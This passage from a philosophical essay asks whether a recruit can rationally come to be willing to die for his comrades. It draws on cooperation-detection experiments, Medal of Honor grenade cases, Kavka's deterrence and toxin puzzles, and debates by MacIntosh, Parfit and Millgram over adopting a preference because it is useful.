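| Third new experiment | 158 | 10 to 20 minutes, in pairs or threes | 4.00 | 1.69 to 9.50 |
| All six pooled | 702 | 10 to 30 minutes | 2.19 | 1.34 to 3.57 |

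An odds ratio of 2.19 means that if people trust 80 of every 100 cooperators they meet, they also trust about 65 of every 100 defectors. Across the pooled interval, that number of defectors ranges from 53 to 75. So strangers can tell the difference, but a pretender who has half an hour to make an impression is trusted about four-fifths as often as a sincere person.

The pooled figure averages results that differ a good deal, including one outright failure. Sparks and colleagues tentatively connect the failure with group size, because that experiment had the largest groups and so the least conversation per pair. Leaving out the third new experiment, in which players learned one another's choices afterwards, lowers the pooled ratio only slightly, to 1.99. The researchers also excluded anyone who openly promised to defect, since partners always believed such promises and including them would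 have inflated the accuracy. Participants erred towards trust, predicting cooperation more often than they met it. Accuracy also seems to be lower when people judge from photographs or videos, or when those being judged do not expect a game.

Soldiers who live together for months know far more about each other than these students did. They see who shares food when it is short and who is slow to wake for his watch. The little evidence on acquaintances is mixed, though one would expect such knowledge to make people much better judges. In Brosig's experiment, the few participants who already knew each other predicted perfectly. In the first new experiment, acquaintances were right 70 per cent of the time, below the 74.5 per cent expected by chance. Sparks and colleagues note that people can use their knowledge of a friend to deceive him as well as to cooperate with him.

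The stakes differ even more than the length of acquaintance. A person who gives up a dollar for a stranger may well run from a grenade, and a soldier may sincerely but wrongly believe that he would not run. The experiments support the claim that people can detect ordinary goodwill to some extent, but they did not test whether anyone can detect a willingness to die. Comrades may never detect this willingness directly. They may notice that someone is fond of them and assume that he would also die for them.

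### Soldiers who fell on grenades

In Afghanistan in 2010, Lance Corporal Kyle Carpenter, a 21-year-old Marine, fell on a live grenade to protect another Marine, Nick Eufrazio. Both men survived with severe injuries. They had gone through recruit training together, and Carpenter said that he loved Eufrazio "like a brother".

Rusch and Störmer tell this story in *An Evolutionary Perspective on War Heroism* (2015), which examines the 988 awards of the Medal of Honor, the highest American military decoration, for the two World Wars, Korea and Vietnam. They found 143 men who had used their bodies to shield comrades from a grenade or other explosive, of whom only 19 (13 per cent) survived. Joseph Blake's earlier study of such cases, *Death by Hand Grenade* (1978), used 407 awards from the Second World War and Vietnam and compared the branches of the armed forces, according to Rusch's *Studies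 on Documented Historical Cases of Civil and War Heroism* (2016).

These figures allow a rough check on how rare the fatal occasion is. About 35 million Americans served in the four wars, so the medals record one such act for roughly every 245,000 of them. That rate greatly understates the recruit's risk, because most of the 35 million never came near a grenade, and some acts must have gone unrecorded because every witness died. The count also leaves out soldiers who had the chance to cover a grenade and ran. Those occasions count toward the recruit's risk, because he will not run if he becomes devoted.

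Suppose, as a guess, that one in ten of those who served was in close combat, that one in five soldiers who could cover a grenade does so, and that medals record one in ten of these acts. The risk to a devoted soldier in close combat is then about 1 in 490, or 0.2 per cent. This is double the invented figure of 1 in 1,000 but only a tenth of the 2 per cent at which the recruit would break even. Even if the guesses made the risk several times too low, it would still be below the break-even point. But they cover only grenades and similar devices, and a devoted soldier also runs other risks for his friends. Rusch and Störmer class 272 of the 988 awards as rescues, in which a man saved or tried to save comrades by means other than fighting. Even if all 143 men who covered explosives belong to that class, the other 129 risked their lives for comrades in some other way.

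Medal counts also depend on the committees that award medals, and Rusch warns that their choices may bias the sample. King and Bury, in *Above and Beyond the Call of Duty*, describe a debate over whether the Medal of Honor, which typically went to men who killed the enemy, now goes to those who save lives. If committees' preferences can shift like that, awards for covering grenades could rise or fall without any change in how often soldiers do it.

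The evidence about motive is weaker than the evidence about frequency. Marines received 19 per cent of all medals but 42 per cent of those for covering explosives. Rusch and Störmer suspect that the Marines' very hard recruit training creates bonds like those between relatives. They cite a 2014 study by Harvey Whitehouse and colleagues, which found that Libyan revolutionaries formed such bonds with one another. This fits Swann's experiments on people strongly fused with a group.

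But Marines may also have met more grenades at close range, or learned from the stories of earlier Marines what a good Marine does. Rusch and Störmer say that their data are correlational and that they cannot rule out other explanations, some of which they offer themselves. The men who covered explosives were more often on the defensive than the other medal winners (53 per cent against 38 per cent), which might mean that being under attack brings out a protective instinct. It might equally mean that men holding a position have grenades thrown at them and cannot get away. Officers were rare among them, perhaps because officers do less close fighting.

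Soldiers may also risk their lives for reasons other than love of particular friends. Blomberg, Hess and Raviv, in *Where Have All the Heroes Gone?*, propose an economic theory in which heroism depends partly on public reward. A medal is a poor reason for a self-interested man to do something that kills 87 per cent of those who try it, but it might move someone who wanted glory or cared about his family's standing. *Organizational Weapons*, a paper on why armies hold together, questions whether loyalty to a small group of friends explains why soldiers fight, and gives more weight to their identification with the army. If that is right, a recruit who made no friends could still acquire the willingness to die from the institution, and he would carry the risk without the benefits that were supposed to justify it.

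None of this is a reason to doubt that the preference in Kavka's case is possible. Some soldiers do cover grenades, and at least one has described his bond with the man he saved as love. But the medals are little guide to how many soldiers would do it out of love, or how many who felt the same love would find that they could not.

### Pretending to care

A cunning recruit might try to get the benefits of concern by only pretending to care about his comrades. He will share his food, laugh at their jokes, ask after their children and let them think that he would die for them. He will dive away if a grenade lands, but he will probably never face that test.

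But smaller tests come all the time. Somebody needs half his water, or needs him to take a watch or help with a stretcher. He has to pass most of these tests to keep his reputation, so he takes on nearly all the everyday burdens of friendship. He avoids the grenade, any other mortal danger he can find an excuse to escape, and the grief of losing people he loves.

Whether this is a good bargain depends on how the value of friendship divides. Let *i* be the internal benefit of caring, after subtracting grief, and *s* the value of the comrades' response to someone they trust. Let *q* be the share of that response that a pretender manages to get, and *c* the effort and worry of keeping up the act. As before, *p* is the chance of dying for the others and *L* the loss if that happens. Then:

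Real concern = *i* + *s* − *pL*

Pretence = *qs* − *c*

Pretence is better when *pL* is greater than *i* + (1 − *q*)*s* + *c*, that is, when the danger he escapes outweighs the inner life he misses, the trust he fails to win and the trouble of pretending combined.

Suppose that 0.6 of the year's benefit is internal and 0.4 comes from the others, that the pretender gets four-fifths of their response, as the experiments with strangers might suggest, and that keeping up the act takes away 0.1. These numbers are invented except for the four-fifths, which is only a rough guide. At a risk of 1 in 1,000, real concern is worth 0.95 years and pretence 0.22. Pretence overtakes real concern only when the risk reaches about 1.6 per cent. Between 1.6 and 2 per cent, real concern is still better than keeping his distance, but pretending is better than either.

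The pretender does best where he needs to impress people only briefly. On a dangerous two-week operation with strangers, there may be no time for real friendship, and the others will have to judge him by his manner. If their response is worth 0.1 of a year and he loses 0.01 by pretending, pretence is worth 0.07. Real concern, if he could develop it in time, would be worth only 0.05 at a risk of 1 in 1,000. A gifted actor has an advantage anywhere, since for him *q* is high and *c* is low. In a unit that is losing most of its men, grief may make *i* negative, and pretence could then be the better policy even if nobody ever threw a grenade.

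In a long posting with moderate losses, though, the internal benefit is likely to decide the matter, and pretending cannot provide it. The pretender may enjoy the card games and the company. But when Tom hears that his daughter has recovered from a fever, the pretender only acts pleased. He does not share his comrades' hopes, so they give him nothing more to live for.

Their affection is also worth less to him if he is like most people. Schmidtz argues that people want to deserve the regard of others, not just have it, and want "real rapport with others, not merely a sham". He quotes Gerald Postema's observation that a truly successful deceiver cuts himself off from the only community that could confirm his sense of who he is. When the others praise the pretender's loyalty, they are praising a character he plays. A recruit who does not mind this loses less by pretending, but one who went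 looking for friends because he was lonely would fail by his own standard, since nobody would know what he really thought.

Some soldiers do better than both the devoted man and the pretender. They love their comrades and sincerely believe they would die for them, but would in fact flinch. Such a soldier has the full internal benefit. He also has his comrades' full trust, because he is not hiding anything they could detect. Yet he would survive the grenade, though perhaps without much peace of mind. This is ideal from the recruit's selfish point of view, but he cannot plan on it. If he intends to flinch, he no longer sincerely believes he would stay, so he is only pretending.

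The pretender's plan may not last either. Schmidtz holds that people form their characters through what they repeatedly do. A man who spends a year sharing his food and sitting up with the sick may therefore come to feel the concern he set out to imitate, and may no longer want to dive away when a grenade lands.

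## Cases where only the intention pays: deterrence and the toxin

Comrades may see through a soldier who only pretends to care about them. Kavka (1978), in *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, describes a government that risks nuclear war if its enemy sees through a bluff, so to be safe it has to sincerely intend something terrible. Five years later he described a person who can win a million dollars by sincerely intending to make herself ill. Both cases are much better known than the grenade case, and they resemble it because someone would gain by becoming ready to do something they now have good reason not to do. But the soldier has the easier task, because by the time he is ready to die for his comrades, he would rather die than lose them.

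### A threat that has to be sincere

Imagine a nation whose rival could destroy it with nuclear weapons. Only the threat of nuclear retaliation will reliably prevent an attack, and the threat has to be sincere, since spies or leaks would probably expose a bluff. If the rival attacked anyway, retaliating would punish its leaders and stop them from dominating the post-war world. It would also kill many millions of innocent people, and the fallout might end the human race.

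Kavka calls this a "special deterrent situation". An agent is in one if he reasonably and correctly believes that:

1. he probably has to intend to retaliate against innocent people in order to prevent an extremely harmful and unjust offence;
2. this intention would very likely prevent the offence;
3. the offence and the retaliation would both do very great harm, and the retaliation would do about as much as the offence, or less;
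4. if the offence happened anyway, he would have conclusive moral reasons not to retaliate.

In *Moral Paradoxes of Nuclear Deterrence* (1987), Kavka revised the third condition to require that the harms and their probabilities together substantially favour having the intention. He expects few real situations to meet all four conditions, because bluffing usually has a good chance of working.

A nation that sincerely intends to retaliate if attacked can reduce the expected harm, even if it would certainly carry out the threat. Suppose, for illustration, that an attack would do 100 units of harm and retaliation another 100, and that the chance of an attack is 20 per cent without a sincere threat and 1 per cent with one. The expected harm is then 0.2 × 100 = 20 without the threat and 0.01 × 200 = 2 with it. But once the attack has come, retaliating adds 100 units of harm and prevents nothing.

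Many philosophers have assumed that it is wrong to intend what one knows to be wrong. Kavka calls this the Wrongful Intentions Principle and thinks it fails here. He assumes that when enormous harm and serious injustice are at stake, people should do whatever has the best expected consequences, provided they run at most a small risk of doing something inherently evil. On that assumption, the nation should form the intention but not act on it.

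Deterrence also raises problems for two other principles. According to the Right-Good Principle, an act is right if and only if a morally good person would do it in the same situation. Kavka argues that a good person could not form the intention to retaliate, even where forming it would be right. Such a person would have to become worse to protect others, which conflicts with the Virtue Preservation Principle, that it is wrong to deliberately make oneself less virtuous.

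James Sterba defends the usual view, that it is wrong to intend a wrongful act, with the example of a gunman who sincerely threatens to shoot his victim. The gunman hopes not to shoot and probably won't need to, but his intention is still wrong. Kavka replies that this gunman is not preventing any serious injustice. If the victim had stolen money that the gunman needed at once for an operation to save his child's life, it would be much less clear that his intention was wrong. This answers Sterba's example, but it will not persuade anyone who thinks the father's intention is wrong too.

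### Effects that do not depend on the act

Intentions usually matter because people carry them out, but some have what Kavka calls autonomous effects, which come from having the intention, whether or not it is carried out. The nation's intention to retaliate, for example, keeps the rival from attacking. In his later book, Kavka calls an intention "problematic" when carrying it out would have bad effects but having it can be expected to do more good than harm because of its autonomous effects.

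He also explains how such an intention can look both sensible and foolish. A deliberately formed intention is the last stage of forming it and the first stage of carrying it out, and we can judge it as part of either act. The two judgements normally agree, because people usually form an intention in order to act on it.

Preferences can have autonomous effects too. The soldier's willingness to die for his comrades may be part of a friendship that makes his life better, whether or not a grenade ever lands. But he has to act on his concern for them in smaller ways, so the benefits are autonomous effects of his willingness to die, not of his concern as a whole.

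### Why the deterrer cannot simply decide

Kavka claims that an agent who is both rational and morally good cannot form the intention to retaliate, and describes him as a captive "in the prison of his own virtue". The agent knows that he would have conclusive moral reasons not to retaliate. If he does not treat those reasons as conclusive for himself, he is not good. If he does, but is still disposed to retaliate, he is disposed to act against his own view of what he has most reason to do, and so he is irrational. He can pledge to retaliate, but this is only trying to form the intention.

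To escape this problem, the defender has to change himself. Strategists had already suggested that a defender whose threats nobody believes could hand control to someone known to be vengeful, or to a machine that retaliates automatically. Kavka adds that a defender could also hand control to his own future self. The defender could undergo something like a re-education programme, hoping to come to care more about retribution than about innocent lives. Kavka compares this attitude to that of a lazy but ambitious student who enrols at a fine college hoping that his classmates' habits will "rub off" on him. The recruit who settles in among his comrades is in a similar position, except that he need not be trying to change himself.

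Thomas Nagel appears to think the idea of justifiably sacrificing one's moral integrity is incoherent, because a person who was justified in doing so would keep his integrity. Kavka answers that someone can justifiably start a process that later makes him a worse person.

He also distinguishes deliberately risking killing someone from risking deliberately killing someone. A driver who speeds to hospital with a sick passenger deliberately risks killing someone, since he knows he may cause a fatal accident. A mild-mannered youth who joins a violent gang risks deliberately killing someone, because the gang may turn him into someone who chooses to kill. The recruit is like the youth, except that he risks one day choosing his own death.

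But few people would call the recruit's change a corruption. Kavka notes that we tend to admire most the deterrer who sincerely tries to corrupt himself and fails because he is too virtuous, whereas nobody would admire a recruit more for trying to love his comrades and failing.

The recruit's willingness to die is also a side effect of the friendship he wants, not a means to anything. In a footnote that draws on a suggestion by Robert Adams, Kavka mentions a social worker who joins a gang to reform it, expecting to absorb some of its values. Some moralists would excuse her because the corruption is a side effect, but they could not excuse the deterrer, who needs the corrupt intention itself. The recruit is more like the social worker in this respect.

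Kavka's original argument is about morality, while the soldier's is about self-interest. The two can diverge, since, as Kavka points out, a government that wanted revenge and cared nothing for foreigners could retaliate rationally but immorally. If the government does not want revenge, however, the moral argument has an exact counterpart for rationality, which is that it can be rational to try to make oneself less rational. The soldier does not have to make himself less rational, because his new ranking of outcomes is as coherent as his old one.

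*Deterrence and the Fragility of Rationality* (Kroon 1996) argues that the deterrer does not have to change. Kroon accepts that intending to retaliate can be rational while retaliating is not, but holds that a fully rational agent can form the intention. He points out that a rational person may be disposed to act irrationally in circumstances she tries hard to avoid. His example is Smith, who would become psychotic if her enemies did a certain thing to her. Because this prospect deters them, she declines treatments that might cure her, and declining seems perfectly rational.

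Kroon grants that Smith does not intend to behave psychotically, so he needs a further argument about intentions. Part of that argument is that rational people need not check whether an act would be rational before choosing it. This is true of most everyday choices, but it helps the deterrer less, because the deterrer has already checked and knows the answer.

### A million dollars for an intention

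The deterrer has a conditional intention to retaliate if the rival attacks. In *The Toxin Puzzle*, Kavka (1983) shows that the same difficulty arises with an unconditional intention. An eccentric billionaire shows a woman a vial of toxin that would make her painfully ill for a day but cause no lasting harm. He will pay her a million dollars tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, she intends to drink it tomorrow afternoon. A brain scanner, which she trusts completely, will detect whether she has the intention. She does not have to drink the toxin to get the money, and she is free to change her mind after she is paid.

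In Kavka's toxin puzzle, a person will receive a million dollars if at midnight she intends to drink a toxin the following afternoon that would make her ill for a day. She doesn't have to drink it to get the money. Suppose the money is worth 100 to her and the illness takes away 10. Intending to drink and then drinking is worth 90, intending to drink and then not drinking is worth 100, and doing neither is worth 0. She would like the 100, but if she plans at midnight not to drink, she doesn't intend to drink and won't get the money. She would happily settle for 90, but by the afternoon she will either have the money or not, and in both cases she will be 10 better off if she doesn't drink.

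Levy (2009), in *On the Rationalist Solution to Gregory Kavka's Toxin Puzzle*, sets out the reasoning in steps. Slightly shortened, they are:

1. Nothing she does tomorrow afternoon can affect whether she has won the money.
2. She will therefore have no good reason to drink the toxin.
3. She will have a substantial reason not to drink it, because it will hurt.
4. She knows all this tonight.
5. Nobody can intend to do something that she believes she will have no good reason to do and a substantial reason not to do.
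6. She therefore cannot intend tonight to drink the toxin, and cannot win the money.

Kavka considers several ways she could come to intend to drink the toxin. She could sign an agreement to give away everything she owns if she fails to drink it, hire a killer to shoot her if she fails, or have a hypnotist implant the intention, but he stipulates that the contract forbids all such tricks. Muttering "I will drink that toxin" until midnight would not amount to intending to drink it. Someone who took pride in never breaking a promise to herself might be able to form the intention, but she is not that sort of person.

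Kavka concludes that our intentions, like our beliefs, are only partly under our control. If the billionaire offered someone a million dollars to believe that there was an elephant in her kitchen, she could not believe it just because she wanted the money. Beliefs depend on evidence, and intentions similarly depend on reasons for acting. *Intentions, Reasons, and Beliefs* (Mele 1992) describes the puzzle as one in which people seem to have an excellent reason to intend something and no reason at all to do it.

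Step 5 is the controversial one. People sometimes form an intention for the sake of having it. Rudy-Hiller (2019) observes in *So why can't you intend to drink the toxin?* that someone may decide now between two options so that she can stop thinking about the matter and get on with important work. But she usually also has some reason to do what she decides on, whereas the woman with the vial has no reason to drink the toxin.

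Rudy-Hiller also discusses a stranger exception, devised by Mele. Ted is under a curse that makes him drink any vial of toxin he comes across. He cannot choose whether to drink, only whether to drink intentionally, and his intentions last unless he has a sufficient reason to drop them. Ted can intend to drink the toxin and collect the million, although he gains nothing by drinking it.

Mele infers that the real obstacle for ordinary people is their belief that they will not even try to drink the toxin. Rudy-Hiller thinks the more basic obstacle is their belief that they will have no motive that could explain drinking it on purpose. The devoted soldier faces none of these obstacles. When he thinks about a grenade landing, he believes he would have a good reason to fall on it, expects that he would try, and knows what would move him to do it.

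### Whether drinking could be rational after all

Some philosophers think an ordinary person can win the money, because drinking the toxin would be rational once she had formed the intention. Levy calls this the rationalist solution. It depends on the principle that if it is rational to intend to do something in circumstances one foresees, it is rational to do it when those circumstances arise, whatever one prefers by then. The woman's reason to drink would be that she rationally formed the intention the night before and nothing unexpected has happened since.

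One defence of the principle is that she has made herself a promise. Levy replies that she made it to get rich and has since got what she wanted, so she wrongs nobody by breaking it. At most, the promise gives her a practical obligation meant to serve her own interests, and she now serves them better by staying well.

David Gauthier offers a more ambitious defence, in keeping with his view that an act is rational if the disposition behind it is. He compares whole courses of action: intending to drink the toxin and drinking it is worth 90, and doing neither is worth 0. He leaves out intending to drink and then not drinking, which would be worth 100, because nobody can coherently plan to intend something and then not do it. He concludes that the woman should form the intention and drink the toxin.

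Levy agrees that this course is better than doing neither, but denies that every act in it must be rational. Gauthier judges courses of action by their results, and Levy argues that Gauthier should judge individual acts the same way. By that standard, the woman should leave the vial alone. A rational course of action can therefore include an irrational act, a possibility Levy calls "rational irrationality".

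This argument is not conclusive, because Gauthier could judge courses by their results and acts by the courses they belong to, as some people judge rules by their results and acts by the rules. Levy thinks Gauthier has to justify treating the two differently and has not done so. The details of the case favour Levy. Drinking the toxin does nothing to bring in money that is already in the bank, whereas swallowing the last bitter pill in a course of medicine helps to cure the patient. The woman's readiness to drink helped her get the money, but she no longer needs it by the afternoon.

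Even if Levy is right, he has only removed one reason for thinking that she can form the intention, so Kavka's explanation of her difficulty still stands. Levy has not shown that she cannot form it.

### The three cases compared

| | Deterrence | Toxin | Grenade |
|---|---|---|---|
| What produces the benefit? | The rival believes the threat | The scanner detects the intention | The soldier enjoys his friendships, and his comrades trust him |
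| Does the benefit come before the act? | Yes, for as long as the rival does not attack | Yes, by several hours | Yes, throughout the posting |
| How likely is the act? | Very unlikely, because the intention deters the attack | She will certainly have the chance to drink, but no reason to | Very unlikely, because such grenades are rare |
| Does the agent's ranking change? | It has to, on Kavka's view, if he starts out rational and good | No | Yes |
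| How long does the change take? | As long as re-education takes | No change, and she has only until midnight | A year or more |

The low odds of a grenade landing make friendship a good choice for the soldier, but they do not explain why he can become willing to die. Suppose the billionaire tells the woman he will almost certainly smash the vial at dawn, and she need only intend to drink the toxin if it survives. Her chance of becoming ill is now tiny, but she still knows she would have no reason to drink from an unbroken vial, so the intention is no easier to form. If a grenade were certain to land, friendship would be a terrible choice for the soldier, but he could still come to love his comrades.

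The soldier can become willing to die because his ranking changes. Unlike in the other two cases, the change also connects the benefit to the act. A million dollars already in the bank is no reason to drink the toxin, and the hope of preventing an attack is no reason to retaliate after one. The soldier's life is better because these men matter to him, and he would fall on the grenade for the same reason.

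With more time, the woman might do what the soldier does. If the billionaire gave her a year's notice, she could start by resolving to get up at six every morning, go on to harder resolutions, and gradually become someone who takes pride in keeping them. If she succeeded, she would have a reason of her own to drink the toxin, and she could sincerely intend to. Duncan MacIntosh's proposal that a deterrer should come to prefer retaliating would similarly bring deterrence closer to the soldier's case.

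### Whether the paradox has only moved

An objector could say that this only moves the paradox earlier. The recruit would refuse to fall on a grenade today, yet today he chooses to become someone who would. He seems to be indirectly choosing an act that he has good reason not to choose directly.

But the soldier's choice today is to make friends, and his present preferences favour that. He only has to predict that he might fall on a grenade, not intend to. At midnight the woman must intend to drink the toxin while knowing that her preferences will not change and will give her no reason to drink it. The soldier is never in her position, because he has no intention of dying for anyone while he still ranks his own life first, and by the time he would die for the others, he has a reason to.

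The recruit must accept that he may later act against his present preferences. That is strange, but people accept it in less dramatic cases. A woman who takes a job abroad for two years may want above all to come home at the end, while knowing that by then she may prefer to stay. She can sensibly go anyway if the job is good enough and she is unlikely enough to stay. Her present and future preferences may conflict, but she does not have to hold both at once.

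The recruit would again face something closer to the toxin puzzle if he tried to produce the feeling directly. If he were told to love his comrades by midnight, he would do no better than the woman with the vial. Loving them would make his days more pleasant, but that does not make them more lovable, just as the million dollars does not make the toxin more worth drinking. He can only decide how to behave towards them and hope that the feeling follows.

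## Whether a preference can be changed because having it pays

A recruit who tried to love his comrades by midnight would fail, but philosophers disagree about why. Human feelings may change too slowly, or the attempt may be confused because the usefulness of a preference is the wrong sort of reason for having it. MacIntosh accepts the first explanation. He thinks usefulness is a good reason to have a preference, and that an ideally rational person would acquire a preference on seeing that having it would be useful.

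Kavka's argument about risk requires only that the recruit have a reason to do things that will eventually make him care. MacIntosh makes the stronger claim that coming to care can itself be a response to a reason, as when someone sees wet windows and comes to believe that it is raining. If MacIntosh is wrong, the recruit can only cause himself to care, as he might get a suntan by lying in the sun.

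### A fourth ground for preferring something

According to MacIntosh, philosophers have traditionally accepted three grounds for preferring a thing: it has objective value, it has a feature one already likes for its own sake, or it would help bring about something one wants. He adds a fourth, that *preferring* the thing would help bring about something one wants. The table shows how each ground applies to a recruit wondering whether to prefer that his friend Tom survive the war.

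| Ground | Why prefer that Tom survive? |
|---|---|
| Objective value | Tom's life is worth saving, whether or not anyone cares about it |
| A feature already liked | Tom is kind, and the recruit already wants kind people to do well |
| A means to something wanted | Tom guards the recruit's flank |
| MacIntosh's addition | Wanting Tom to survive would make the recruit's own life better |

MacIntosh argues from the recruit's advantage, but his argument supports an intrinsic preference, because the recruit benefits only if he wants Tom to survive for Tom's sake. MacIntosh warns against confusing an instrumental preference with an intrinsic preference that one has instrumental reasons to adopt.

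He thinks such changes happen in ordinary life. A teenager who wants to be accepted learns that his peers will accept him only if he stops caring so much about their approval. If he manages to care less, he gains the acceptance he wanted.

MacIntosh (1991), in *Preference's Progress*, states a general test. A set of preferences P is rational to have just if no other set would do better at bringing about what P ranks highly. If V(Q) is the expected utility, measured by P, of having the set Q, then:

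P is rational to have if and only if V(P) ≥ V(Q) for every other set Q

In the earlier invented example, the recruit expects 50 years if he keeps his distance. If he becomes devoted to his comrades, he expects 0.999 × 51 + 0.001 × 1 = 50.95 years, counting the friendships as worth a year. His self-regarding preferences therefore fail the test, because he would do better by their own standard if he had different preferences.

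Most preferences pass the test because, as MacIntosh points out, people who want a thing usually try to get it, which makes them more likely to succeed. A woman who wants to play the piano well would be unlikely to play better if she did not care about music. The test also doesn't require people to justify the preferences they start with. A child who likes chocolate and one who likes anything but chocolate may both be rational.

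This bears on Derek Parfit and Jonathan Dancy's argument that desires cannot give us reasons, because a desire that did so would also have to give us a reason to keep it. Shemmer (2014), in *Self-governance, reasons and self-determination*, thinks the argument fails. But he accepts that if our reasons come from our desires, as followers of Hume believe, then whatever settles how we should act also partly settles what sort of people we should be. On MacIntosh's test, a desire usually gives its owner a reason to keep it, because keeping it helps to satisfy it, but in unusual cases like the recruit's, the desire gives its owner a reason to replace it.

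### The deterrer who comes to prefer retaliation

MacIntosh's main example is a deterrer who can prevent a nuclear attack only by sincerely intending to retaliate. The deterrer hates harm, and retaliating after an attack would only add to it. MacIntosh proposes that, before any attack, the deterrer come to prefer retaliation for its own sake. He can then sincerely intend to retaliate, because he would most want to retaliate if an attack came.

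MacIntosh supposes that retaliation would do 50 units of harm. If the deterrer adopts the new preference, he has a 99 per cent chance of saving 100 units because no attack comes, and a 1 per cent chance of an attack and retaliation that together do 100 units of harm. The expected utility is 0.99 × 100 − 0.01 × 100 = 98, though MacIntosh prints 97.9. He compares this with 50 for refusing to retaliate.

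Retaliation accounts for 50 of the 100 units of harm in the worst case, so the attack must account for the other 50. In MacIntosh's version, the rival is certain to attack a nation that is not ready to retaliate. If only harm is counted, the deterrer can therefore expect 50 units if he keeps his old preferences and 0.01 × 100 = 1 unit if he changes them.

Someone who hates harm also has a reason not to want to retaliate, because retaliation is harmful. MacIntosh agrees, but thinks the deterrer has a stronger reason to want to retaliate. The deterrer dislikes retaliation only because of the harm it does, and he expects that coming to prefer it will prevent much more harm than it causes.

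MacIntosh wants the change to be as small as possible. The deterrer should still hate harm in every other case, and the woman in the toxin puzzle should still avoid nausea unless she had to intend it to win a million dollars. MacIntosh denies that this would make her preferences incoherent. She can like nausea that comes with a fortune and still hate nausea that comes with nothing, because they are different packages.

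But the same advice causes trouble in the soldier's case. An ideally flexible recruit would love his comrades in every situation except the one where loving them would get him killed, as long as the exception did not spoil the friendship and nobody could detect it. By MacIntosh's test, that would be better than full devotion. Hooker replied to this kind of proposal that people cannot adjust their feelings so finely. If so, the soldier's willingness to die is worth adopting partly because his feelings are inflexible, and MacIntosh regards that inflexibility as a shortcoming.

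### A fact about the caring, not about the comrades

Parfit's *On What Matters* (2011) distinguishes two kinds of reason that someone might offer for an attitude. An object-given reason is a fact about the attitude's object, such as Tom's kindness, which is a reason for the recruit to want him to live. A state-given reason is a fact about having the attitude, such as the fact that the recruit would be happier if he cared about Tom. Every reason that MacIntosh's fourth ground supplies is state-given.

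Many philosophers think that state-given reasons are the wrong kind of reason for an attitude. Belief is the clearest case. Suppose a rich man offers a gambler ten thousand pounds to believe that the next toss of a fair coin will land heads. The money would make the belief worth having, but it is no evidence that the coin will land heads. Similarly, the pleasure the recruit would get from caring about Tom is not a fact about Tom. He might get just as much pleasure from caring about whoever had the next bunk.

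The objection is strongest if reasons for desire come from the value of what we desire. On a view described in *Can Desires Provide Reasons for Action?*, my reason for going to the shop is that the ice cream there would be pleasant to eat, and my wanting it adds no further reason. We can enjoy things we didn't want to do, as when someone enjoys exercise after a friend drags him to the gym. On this view, the recruit's reason to want Tom to live must come from the value of Tom's life, not from the usefulness of wanting it.

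MacIntosh quotes a related objection from Kavka, who refereed the article. If we have one preference only because it serves another, and that one only because it serves a third, it is hard to see why satisfying any of them should matter. Kavka thought preferences had to be "anchored in the features of the targeted states of affairs".

MacIntosh answers that the regress stops at preferences that need no justification. If someone wants a thing for its own sake, it already matters to him, even if he was born wanting it. Objective value would not explain this any better, because a person can believe something is good and still not care about it. This answers the regress well, but it does not settle whether usefulness is a reason to *start* wanting something.

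MacIntosh denies that preference is like belief in this respect. Believing something for money violates the standards of evidence, but he thinks no comparable standard rules out adopting an intrinsic preference because it is useful. *Reasons to Desire and Desiring at Will* (Verdejo 2017) describes a continuing dispute about this. Some philosophers think rational desire, unlike rational belief, is under no such constraints, while others require it to be consistent. The soldier's new ranking is coherent, so it meets that requirement.

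He may have more trouble with the standard proposed in *Desire's Own Reasons*, on which a desire is correct when its satisfaction would also be satisfactory to the person who has it. By this standard, a man who longs for a trophy and feels nothing when he wins it had an incorrect desire. The soldier's wish to see Tom get home would probably pass. His willingness to die is harder to assess, because he would not be alive to find the result satisfactory. Either way, whether the desire is correct depends on how he would find its fulfilment, not on the benefit of having the desire.

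MacIntosh also considers the difficulty that an argument that it would be good to prefer something seems to support only a *wish* to prefer it. A smoker convinced that he would be better off disliking cigarettes may wish he disliked them, yet like them as much as ever. MacIntosh replies that in cases like deterrence, showing that it is preferable to prefer retaliation also shows that retaliation is preferable. But his opponents deny exactly this, and the case gives them no independent reason to accept it.

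MacIntosh could still say that the smoker and the recruit would respond to usefulness if they were fully rational. He thinks people whose preferences will not change have an excuse, because nobody can do what is psychologically impossible. But some preferences change at once for the right kind of reason. If a hungry man learns that the cook has spat in the soup, he stops wanting it. If someone then offers him a hundred pounds to want the soup for its own sake, he still won't want it, though he may force down a bowl in the hope of being paid. His appetite responds to facts about the soup but not to facts about the value of wanting it. This does not refute MacIntosh, since he could claim that an ideally rational appetite would respond to both. But it makes general inflexibility a poor explanation of why the offer fails to change what the man wants.

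### Millgram's argument against desiring at will

The American philosopher Elijah Millgram, in *Practical Induction* (1997), argues that nobody can rationally desire things at will, and that the reason lies in what desires are. His target is the instrumental view of rationality, in the form that treats desires as reasons needing no further support. Shemmer (2005), in *Instrumentalism and Desiring at Will*, discusses the argument in detail. It runs roughly as follows:

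1. If desires give us reasons all by themselves, they do not depend on any other facts for their justification.
2. We could then rationally desire whatever we wanted, whenever we wanted.
3. We cannot rationally do this, even in principle.
4. So desires do not give us reasons all by themselves.

Millgram defends step 3 by imagining a pill that produces desires, so that nobody can blame a failure to acquire one on a lack of means. Suppose a man takes the pill and feels drawn to an expensive gadget that he has no use for and would not enjoy. Millgram thinks the man would find it crazy to spend money because of this pull. He also thinks that for something to be a desire, a person must treat it as a basis for deciding what to do. If the man will not treat the pull this way, it is not really a desire, so the pill has not worked.

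In a review of Millgram's book, Buckareff explains the underlying idea in terms of "backward-directed" commitments. Someone who draws conclusions from a belief is committed to there being grounds for it, and should give it up if the grounds turn out to be bad. Millgram thinks desires involve similar commitments because people reason from them too. Wanting to have a desire supplies no grounds for the desire itself.

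The philosopher Sydney Shoemaker replied that if a person could change at will whether broccoli tasted good to him, he could also change at will whether he wanted to eat it. If people cannot change their tastes this way, that is only a fact about human beings. Shemmer thinks this reply concedes too much, because the new desire for broccoli would depend on the new taste. Someone who wants broccoli for its taste wants it partly as a means, but the dispute is about wanting things for their own sake.

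Shemmer's own reply is that until we know what state the pill produces, we cannot say whether acting on that state would be irrational. If the pill produces a real desire, a defender of the instrumental view can say that the man has a reason to buy the gadget. If it produces something else, the pill is a bad one, and its failure does not show whether a better one is possible. Whether I take an odd urge seriously depends on what I think it is, and Millgram's story leaves this open. Shemmer is right that the example does not prove an impossibility. But the man's reluctance to pay is natural, and anyone who finds it reasonable will see some force in Millgram's view.

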